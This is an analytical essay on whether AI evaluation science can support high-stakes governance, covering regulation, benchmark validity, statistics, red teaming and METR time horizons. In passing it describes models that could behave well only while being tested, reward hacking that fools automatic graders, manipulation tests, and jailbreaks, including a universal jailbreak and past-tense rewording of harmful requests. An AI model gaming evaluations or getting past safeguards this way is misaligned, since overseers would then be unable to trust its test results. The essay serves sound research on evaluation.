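# Is the science of AI evaluations mature enough to guide high-stakes governance?

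## What governments and companies ask evaluations to decide

An AI evaluation is a structured test in which the tester gives a model a task or places it in a situation, records what it does, and scores the record by a rule chosen in advance. A benchmark is an evaluation whose tasks and scoring rule stay fixed so that people can compare models. Machine learning researchers have long relied on benchmarks, mostly to learn which of two systems was better. Since about 2023, governments and AI companies have also used evaluations to help decide whether a new model may be released, what safeguards it needs, and whether it is dangerous enough to trigger special rules. Many of the people who build the tests doubt that they are good enough to support these decisions.

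*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of manipulation called "Make-me-say". The model chats with a person who does not know about the game, and it wins if it leads that person to say a word the testers picked beforehand. A model that frequently wins has some skill at manipulation. The game is a capability test, which measures what a model can do when given a task. Measuring a model's propensity to manipulate people without being asked requires a different kind of test, which Shevlane and colleagues call an "alignment evaluation".

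Propensity is harder to test than capability. To test a capability, testers can use better prompts, tools or extra training to bring out the most a model can do, which the field calls elicitation. To test a propensity, they have to guess which situations would bring out the bad behaviour, and they often can't safely stage the situations that matter most. Shevlane and colleagues point out that if a chatbot says "no" when a tester asks whether it objects to being shut down, that is almost no evidence of what it would do with a real chance to prevent the shutdown.

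### The 2023 case for regulating by evaluation

Two papers from mid-2023 argued for basing regulation on tests like these. Shevlane and colleagues published the first in May, and Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation* in July. The lead authors came from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and several people worked on both papers. OpenAI staff also contributed to both, and Anthropic had an author on the first, so companies whose models would be tested helped make the case for testing them.

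Somebody has to examine general-purpose models themselves, the argument goes, because developers don't pick a model's abilities one by one. They train it on an enormous body of text and find out afterwards what it can do, sometimes long afterwards. A regulator who sorts AI by its use, as the EU's draft AI Act did with its list of "high-risk" applications, can therefore overlook a dangerous model inside a harmless product, such as one that is good at cyberattacks.

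Shevlane and colleagues consider only extreme harms, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause such a harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals its developers never intended. The developer of such a model would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence, from propensity tests, that the model behaves as intended. Capability tests therefore matter a lot to developers, because neither requirement applies after a clean result. Shevlane and colleagues still want developers to keep monitoring and re-evaluating a model after release, when users may find new applications or new ways of prompting it.

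The test results go into a risk assessment, which informs decisions about training (whether to start, delay or pause a run), deployment (whether to release the model, and with what guardrails), what to report to outsiders, and how tightly to guard the model against theft. Shevlane and colleagues wanted the developer, outside researchers and independent auditors all to run tests, an arrangement they compared with the way regulators handle drugs, cars and airliners.

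Anderljung and colleagues proposed a legal framework. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that deployed models are hard to keep from misuse, and that models spread quickly once they are out. In their view, governments would need a process for setting safety standards, a way of seeing what developers are doing, and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. The most relevant standard here is that the results of risk assessments "should determine whether and how the model is deployed".

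That is a much stronger demand than the one in the earlier paper, where results "inform (or bind)" the decision. A rough test can still inform a decision alongside other evidence, but a test that determines the decision has to be right on its own, often enough to withstand challenges from a company with a great deal of money at stake.

Neither group thought the tests were that good. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out its reasoning greatly improved its performance, so any test run at its release would have underestimated its abilities. They warn that a model able to recognise a test (later work calls this evaluation awareness) might behave well only during the test, and that people might trust the results too much. Anderljung and colleagues concede that nobody knows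 where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous". They also concede that their definition of a frontier model, roughly a highly capable general-purpose model that could be dangerous in this way, is too imprecise for a regulator to use.

The reason for testing is that dangerous capabilities can arise without warning and are hard to detect, but this is equally a reason to expect that tests will miss some of them. Shevlane and colleagues reply that evaluation is necessary but not sufficient. That seems right, though it gives little help to a legislator who has to specify in law what happens when a model passes.

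### Summits and institutes

Governments took up the idea within months. At Bletchley Park in England, in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that gave developers of the most capable models a particular responsibility for safety testing. A smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test such models before and after release. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep below them. The thresholds were due by the Paris summit in February 2025, which produced no comparable new commitment on testing and whose closing statement Britain and the United States declined to sign. Of the promises made at the three summits, the one in Seoul came closest to letting a test result decide whether a model is developed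 or deployed. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, international meetings have since turned from safety to sovereignty, investment and adoption, though published safety frameworks are becoming a point of agreement among regulators.

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley meeting, and the United States set up one with the same name inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute and focused on weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than bias and free speech. In June 2025 the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose job is to be industry's contact point for voluntary testing, look for national-security dangers and assess foreign models.

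Both institutes began without any power to stop a release, and they tested models by agreement with the developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the agreements that gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after public release. The agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the testing. The developer therefore decides whether to release a model, and the institutes' findings inform that decision and the government's own preparations.

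### Company frameworks and European law

The documents promised in Seoul are company safety frameworks, which are published policies that link capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability, to the safeguards a model must have once it reaches them. Anthropic published the first well-known framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The company names an ability it fears, such as giving a person with modest training serious help towards a biological weapon, and tests each new model for signs of it. If the model has the ability, or the tests cannot rule it out, the company is supposed to put stronger protections in place before going further. The results determine which safeguards apply and, in the extreme case, whether the company releases the model at all. But the company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and interprets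 the results.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The law presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The evaluations must include red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave or reveal a danger. The requirement took effect in August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice, published the month before, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Its signatories assess their models for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. They must judge the risk acceptable before putting a model on the market.

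Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and, as a last resort, restrict or recall a model. The phrase "state of the art" lets the law keep up as methods improve, which is presumably why the drafters chose it. It also allows a developer to meet the duty with the best tests available, even if those tests are poor.

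### The United States since June 2026

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination. Participating developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive it. The benchmark results therefore determine which models the government asks to see early, and this early access is meant to help defenders fix their systems in time.

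On paper, the decision goes no further. Some officials had spoken of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines in the United States, but the order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The White House finished the voluntary framework on schedule in August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News. With the benchmark classified and the framework unpublished, outside scientists had little to examine. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The Congressional Research Service is also concerned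 that developers can decline to take part and that 30 days may be too short to find what matters.

In practice, the arrangement seems to have been less voluntary than the text suggests. The same Congressional Research Service briefing mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring approval before any advanced model is released would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If this is right, American evaluations already function as something close to a licensing system, but without the published criteria that one would normally have.

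That bill is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of three before Congress in early December 2026, none of which is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation regime and the power to block dangerous models. They differ mainly in who tests the models and how binding the results are. Under MONITOR and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, independent verification organisations would assess models, and FRONTIER contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. Six large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also signed a White House accord on independent audits, as Duball reported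 in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

One clause of the SAFE draft would require more demanding measurement than anything else in these proposals. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, CAISI could make companies keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Enforcing a threshold requires a test that can show whether a model is above or below it, but enforcing a limit on growth requires a scale that can measure how much capabilities grew between last year's model and this year's, and on which the same distance represents the same amount of growth a year later. Regulators could avoid much of the difficulty by limiting inputs such as computing power, which the draft also allows.

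Supporters of the bills are aware of the measurement problem. In a statement on the original FRONTIER Act collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, head of the organisation Fathom, calls AI "hard to measure" and proposes a competitive market of verifiers as the solution. Competition might well produce better tests over time, particularly if verifiers are held accountable for what happens afterwards, but they would start with the same tests as everyone else.

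### China

China's mandatory testing mainly covers what a model says. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services able to influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under a technical standard from early 2024, the developer keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to discrimination and breach of copyright, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The result helps decide whether the service may open to the public. Western rules for frontier models mostly lack a numerical pass mark tied to permission to operate. The acceptability of answers is also easier to measure than the danger that a model helps someone build a weapon, because a regulator can read and judge a sample of answers but cannot sample weapon-building attempts.

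In China, evaluation for severe dangers is voluntary and closer to the Western pattern. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models against the framework in areas including cyber offence, biological and chemical knowledge, deception and self-replication. The findings can guide developers but have no legal force.

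### A yardstick for maturity

In January 2024, Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposed a standard for how good evaluations would have to be in *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’*. If a test result keeps a model off the market, the developer may lose a lot of money and go to court, and Apollo did not think the evaluations of the time would hold up there. Its evidence included a finding that small changes in the formatting of a prompt had moved the accuracy of some open models by as much as 76 percentage points. Google's Gemini Ultra also beat GPT-4 on a well-known benchmark under one method of prompting and lost to it under another.

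Apollo describes three stages of a field's development, using aviation as the example. In a nascent field, researchers are still defining terms and trying out procedures, much as pioneers in the early 1900s were still trying to get aircraft to fly reliably. In a maturing field, practitioners agree informally on good practice but do not yet have enough of a basis for comprehensive law. Apollo places aviation at this stage from about 1920 to 1950. A mature field has formal standards and statistical estimates of confidence, and everyone knows beforehand what follows from a given result. Aviation reached this stage after about 1960. Apollo put the testing of language models for dangerous capabilities near the beginning of this progression.

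The essay lists six questions that a mature field should be able to answer about a test:

- What precisely does it measure, and do experts agree that this is a good way to measure it? The technical term is construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the thing the test claims to measure.
- How much of the range of possible inputs does it cover? A test with a single prompt and no rewordings covers next to nothing.
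- Is the result robust, so that it holds under other conditions, including ones unlike the test?
- Is it replicable, so that a second run gives the same answer?
- Does it come with a statistical guarantee, for example that a bad outcome will occur less than once in 10,000 normal uses?
- How accurately do results on current systems predict the behaviour of future ones?

The guarantee requires more testing than one might expect. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a tester who sees no failures to be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, this chance must be at most 0.05, which requires *n* ≈ 3/*p*. For a rate of one in 10,000, that means about 30,000 trials without a failure. The trials must also resemble normal use, and it is not obvious what that means for rare and deliberate misuse.

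The aviation comparison makes AI evaluation look better than it is, because a model may behave differently when it is being tested and a wing under a load test does not. But the comparison also supports regulators more than it first appears to, because the US regulated aviation before the science of flight was mature. In Apollo's chronology, the Air Commerce Act came in 1926, early in the middle stage and decades before the statistics arrived. The better question may be what a law can reasonably require at each stage. Blocking a model's release requires better answers to most of the six questions than giving the government a month's early access, which can tolerate a fair number of errors.

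AI Evaluation Digest's *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) applauded Apollo's call for a more mature science but questioned its account of a young field. In comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel", it noted that people had been evaluating AI, and thinking about how to do it, long before anyone called the results "evals". The point is fair, but Apollo's essay does credit the long tradition of benchmarks and the researchers on fairness and bias, who had already produced voluntary standards and proposals for audits. It describes the testing of language models for dangerous capabilities as young, not AI evaluation as a whole. Even so, the field's youth may not do much to excuse its immaturity. A year later, *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) also called for a more mature science, contrasting sciences that refine their instruments over time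 with a field that keeps producing static benchmarks and expects them to be obsolete within months.

In a comment on the essay *We need a science of evals* on the forum LessWrong, a reader feared that people would come away wanting standardised numbers to show to "serious people", when the real problem is that nobody can reliably predict much about these systems. Apollo replied that evaluations can prove that a model is able to do something, and can also inform an estimate of the most it could do. The second use is much harder. One successful demonstration proves that a model has a capability, but an upper bound has to hold against every prompt, tool and training trick that someone may think of later. A developer needs that upper bound to say that a model is safe to release.

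## How tests are built and scored, and whether they measure the risk

Testers cannot safely let a model try to help someone build a weapon, so they have to define the ability, choose safe tasks that require it, get the model's best performance on those tasks, score the answers, and estimate how much chance could have affected the result. A mistake at any step can produce a number that looks precise but has little to do with the danger.

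Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) conducted the broadest audit of how researchers handle these steps, *Measuring what Matters*. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Twenty-nine expert reviewers examined the 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models and found at least one weakness in nearly all of them.

The percentages from this review are approximate. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers independently, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that means agreeing about 76% of the time. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It is also not a sample of the danger tests that government institutes run, which may be better or worse, but it does describe common practices in the research field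 those institutes draw on.

### Defining the ability

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned something with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". Most of the abilities also combined several skills. An "agentic" model, for example, has to understand what the user wants, plan, and produce output that other software can read, and a single score does not show which of these it failed at.

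The same problem affects tests for dangerous capabilities. "Serious help towards a biological weapon" might mean supplying facts, fixing failed laboratory work or planning the whole project, and a virology quiz covers only the facts. Bean and colleagues recommend that testers state a working definition, say what it leaves out, score the parts separately and argue for the test's construct validity. Of the papers they reviewed, 53.4% gave some evidence of construct validity. Validity also matters legally because the EU AI Act calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks", as Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) point out in a summary of the review.

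*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) distinguishes performance on a test from the capability behind it. If a system solves 80% of a set of mazes, that score depends on how hard the mazes were, and adding easy ones would change it. A statement that the system reliably solves mazes up to 40 squares across describes its capability, and stays true whatever mix of mazes is used. A capability threshold needs this kind of statement, which requires the tester to know what makes one task harder than another. This is fairly easy to work out for mazes, but nobody has a good account of what makes one attack harder to plan than another.

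### Choosing the tasks

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones. For 12.3%, the researchers used whatever data was at hand. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that uses easy numbers because students sit it without calculators. A model's score on that exam would not predict how well it handles large numbers.

Better sampling helps, but Burden points out that the number of samples needed for a given coverage rises exponentially with the number of dimensions along which tasks vary. If tasks differ in six ways and each has ten settings, there are a million combinations. The usual remedy is to map out the kinds of task that matter and sample from each, either at random or in proportion to importance. In tests for dangerous capabilities, carrying out the complete real-world task is often a crime, so testers have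 to use a partly artificial substitute and argue that it is close enough.

### Getting the model's best performance

Small changes in a test's formatting can affect a model's score. In *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), Anthropic reported that relabelling the options in a well-known multiple-choice test of general knowledge from (A) to (1), or adding a space before an answer, could move accuracy by about five percentage points. Companies also prompted their models differently for this test, which made their published scores hard to compare.

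A tester looking for dangerous abilities has to do more than keep the format fixed. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure used by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures how well models work on their own. METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks and picks a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions. It fixes failures caused by the setup before running a separate, larger set of tasks. Keeping the two sets separate stops the testers from tuning their setup to the tasks that count toward the result. METR also checks whether the model ran out of its allowance of text before it could finish.

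A model's average score can understate the danger from an attacker who can try many times and recognise a good answer. Bean and colleagues describe one team that repeated its trials and found that the highest scores came from answers the model rarely produced. If a model solves a task on 2% of attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

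Testers can plot a model's score against the effort they put in. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A flat curve is more reassuring, but a new way of prompting can still raise the score, as happened with GPT-3.

### Scoring the answers

Most of the benchmarks (81.3%) relied at least partly on exact matching, in which a program compares the model's answer with a stored one. This takes little effort and is repeatable, but it can mark a model wrong for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, a fifth of the benchmarks required a structured output format, and a model can give the right answer in the wrong format.

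Anthropic's 2023 account describes a score that was correct but useless. Some of the company's models had scored zero on a test of social bias, which seemed ideal. A colleague who had helped create the test asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and they weren't. Counting the non-answers would have revealed this immediately. Bean and colleagues recommend this sort of error analysis for every benchmark.

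Automatic scoring of longer tasks is also vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the model satisfies the scoring program without doing the work. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them and correct the scores. It has also found that performance "drops substantially" when graders judge the work as a whole, which suggests that a scoring program can pass work that a demanding employer would send back. Human grading comes closer to measuring what testers care about, but it costs more and is less consistent because graders disagree.

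### How certain is the score?

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. If a model answers a proportion *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%. Cutting the standard error to one point would take 1,600 questions.

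Trivial changes in formatting also shifted scores by about four points when Anthropic tested them. Adding more questions reduces the sampling error but not the formatting error, because every question uses the same format. Testers therefore have to vary the format and report the spread of scores. Otherwise, a company that must stay below a threshold of, say, 82% could pass or fail because of the choice of brackets.

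The bound for rare failures, about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure, is even easier to misread. A single failure raises it to about 4.7/*n*, so supporting a claim of "less than 1 in 10,000" then takes about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000. The trials must also be independent. Suppose a laboratory runs 300 prompts 100 times each without a failure, and the model always responds to a given prompt the same way. The laboratory has 30,000 runs but only 300 independent observations, so its bound is 1 in 100.

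METR's results are some evidence that repeating a test adds much less information than the number of runs suggests. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed these results, which include several runs of each model on each task. The runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, whereas METR's statistical model would predict about 60% if the runs were independent.

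### Contamination and saturation

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally, since developers train on much of the public internet. GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic problems, is a likely case, because some models did markedly worse on new questions of the same kind written by researchers. The main defences are to keep some questions secret, replace them regularly, and put a distinctive marker in published files so that developers can filter them out.

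Secret questions also let evaluators compare public and private results. In March, METR (2026) did this for its own suite, about 15% of which is public. For most models, removing the public tasks made little difference to the headline measure, the length of task a model can complete half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, it cut the figure by 40%, from just under 12 hours to just over 7. Contamination probably wasn't the cause. Anthropic said it had not trained on the tasks, and nearly all of the difference came from a handful of optimisation problems, a type of work at which this model was unusually good elsewhere too. METR concluded that a few tasks can have a large effect on the result. A gap between public and private scores is therefore a reason to check for contamination, but cannot establish it alone.

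Saturation can limit a test even when its scores are accurate. Once the best models solve nearly every task, the test can't distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. For example, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. A saturated test for dangerous capabilities can still show that a model has passed a low threshold, but it can't rule out that the model has also passed a high one.

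### Private testing and public rankings

Even an uncontaminated test can mislead if a developer takes it many times and publishes the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, a group led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, made this its central criticism of Chatbot Arena. On that website, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the organisers, LMArena, turn the votes into a ranking. The paper reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. It also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Training on such data, it estimated, could bring large gains.

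The statistical worry is sound, because if 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will on average be about two standard errors above the true value.

LMArena replied that private testing was open to every developer and that it listed only the score of the model a company released, so no company could report just its highest test result. It disputed several of the numbers, including the share of open models, and pointed out that the largest claimed gain came from a separate benchmark with an AI judge and only 500 questions.

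Fresh votes on the released model remove the luck from its score, but the developer still benefits from having had 27 chances to learn what voters like, which may be a confident tone or a friendly layout. Cohere also competes on the leaderboard, so both sides had a stake. A regulator who receives a test result should ask how many versions the developer tested and who chose which one to report.

### Red teaming

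In red teaming, testers look for any attack that works, rather than using a fixed list of questions as a benchmark does. Each successful attack is solid evidence that the model has a weakness. The practice came to AI from the military and computer security.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found that people used the term "red teaming" for exercises with quite different aims, testers, resources and reporting methods, often without a clear account of what the results would change. They regarded red teaming as useful but thought that presenting it as an answer to every safety worry came close to theatre. They proposed a list of questions to settle before, during and after an exercise, such as which threat it covers, who takes part and what happens to the findings.

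Some later exercises address much of this criticism. In 2025 Anthropic tested a system of filters meant to stop its model from helping with chemical and biological weapons, among other things. It defined a successful attack in advance as a "universal jailbreak", a single method that would get detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions, and paid outsiders to look for one. They found none in an estimated 3,000 hours. Anthropic then let the public try to break a more practical version, which refused fewer harmless requests, for a week. Four people got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

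The two versions differed, so the second result does not refute the first, but it shows that a failed search guarantees little. An attacker learns from each attempt and needs only one to work, so hours of effort are not independent trials and the 3/*n* rule does not apply to them. A red-teaming result is better read as an estimate of the effort an attack takes, based on people with a certain level of skill and access not succeeding in a certain amount of time. Regulators can use that estimate if the developer reports the testers' skill, their access and the time they spent.

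### METR's time horizon

Many of these problems meet in METR's time horizon, probably the best-known measure of AI progress. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model several times and fits a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* sets how steeply this chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*b*). When *b* = 1, this is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

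The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks a model can complete, not how long it can run by itself. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours. On tasks of around that length, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

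METR measures tasks by how long they take humans, which is an intuitive unit, but those times are often unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks had no usable measurement, so METR used an expert's estimate. In its March note, METR estimates that 80% of these expert guesses fall within a factor of four of the true length. The curve METR fits to the results also distorts estimates at the top end. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to show success on every task under 15 minutes, a strict improvement, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper.

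Two reanalyses tested how much uncertainty in human times matters. One of them, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time (how long the best horizon takes to double) changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that was not tested.

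Nguyen and Fithian asked whether equal steps on METR's scale mean equal steps in difficulty, not whether the trend is exponential. They found that among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rises with human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For several models in this range, Nguyen and Fithian's improved estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. Yet METR's published figures almost perfectly match a general ability score that they calculated without converting it into human time. So METR's chart may be a good measure of ability on these tasks, even if the human times on its axis are doubtful.

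Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius always stands for the same difference in temperature. That is a problem for the proposal in Congress to limit how fast capabilities may grow.

The trend's weak point is the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) updated its suite in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, a bigger change than any of ErnestScribbler's variations produced. Extrapolating the trend is even more doubtful. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable models that matched the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

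In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. From the new results, it concluded that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These gains are clearest on tasks where a program can check the answer.

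Models did less well on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year before. These ratings depend on a few experts reading the work, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

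In a pre-release assessment in September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, together with a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in and an interview with one of the company's researchers. The judgement may well be right, but much of the evidence came from the model's developer.

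## Whether test results predict effects and behaviour outside the test

A tester can build a test well, score it accurately and still learn little about what will happen when people use the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, states that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world, and calls this problem the "evaluation gap".

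Poor construct validity explains part of the gap between test results and behaviour outside the test, but some of the gap would remain even if every benchmark measured what it claims to. The report cites an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Testers also cannot anticipate every input. Other researchers got past a model's safety training by rewording a harmful request in the past tense.

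Benchmarks often overstate how useful a model is in practice, according to the report, but a model that underperforms in tests could also have dangerous abilities that nobody detects. A regulator therefore can't correct for these errors by discounting every test result by a standard amount.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, for most kinds of misuse, testing the model alone cannot show whether it is safe. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster emails someone a link to a malicious page. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the model never sees the page, so the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails. They think biology is similar, since most of an attacker's questions would be ordinary scientific ones and the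 hardest parts of the project happen away from the computer.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that red teamers should stop asking whether a model can be misused, because the answer is always yes, and instead find out what attackers can newly do with the best models, early enough for defenders to prepare. They also say evaluators should estimate marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful in any context, and they hold the argument less strongly for accidents and reward hacking.

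A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that the claim is too broad, because some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and deciding which takes judgement. The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that red teaming and training models to refuse are useful.

Their argument about context applies more to positive results, which show that a model has an ability, than to negative ones. If a model has the ability, the amount of harm depends on who uses it, what else they need and who is trying to stop them. If it really lacks the ability, it can't supply it to anyone, whatever the context. But it is harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one.

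A few months before the essay, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind had offered a partial answer in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), which divides evaluation into three layers. For misinformation, for example, a capability test measures how often the model produces false statements. A human interaction study measures whether people believe them, which may depend on who the people are and how the product labels its output. A systemic impact study examines effects on public knowledge and trust in the media, which also depend on institutions such as fact-checkers.

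Weidinger and colleagues gathered the safety evaluations they knew of in October 2023 and found that most tested capabilities and very few covered human interaction or systemic effects. Evaluations before release can give only a partial answer about a model's effects, because systemic effects may not be visible until people use the model widely. Before then, evaluators have to rely on forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies for systemic effects, but they can study human interaction in advance.

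### Why biology benchmarks and uplift studies disagree

Uplift studies compare how well people perform a task with and without AI help. They are an experimental way to estimate marginal risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor want evaluators to do. Two uplift studies in biology, both from February 2026, had very different results.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based benchmark problems relevant to biosecurity. Some novices had language models and others had only the internet, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores.

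*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a preregistered trial in a real laboratory, which randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together formed one workflow. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

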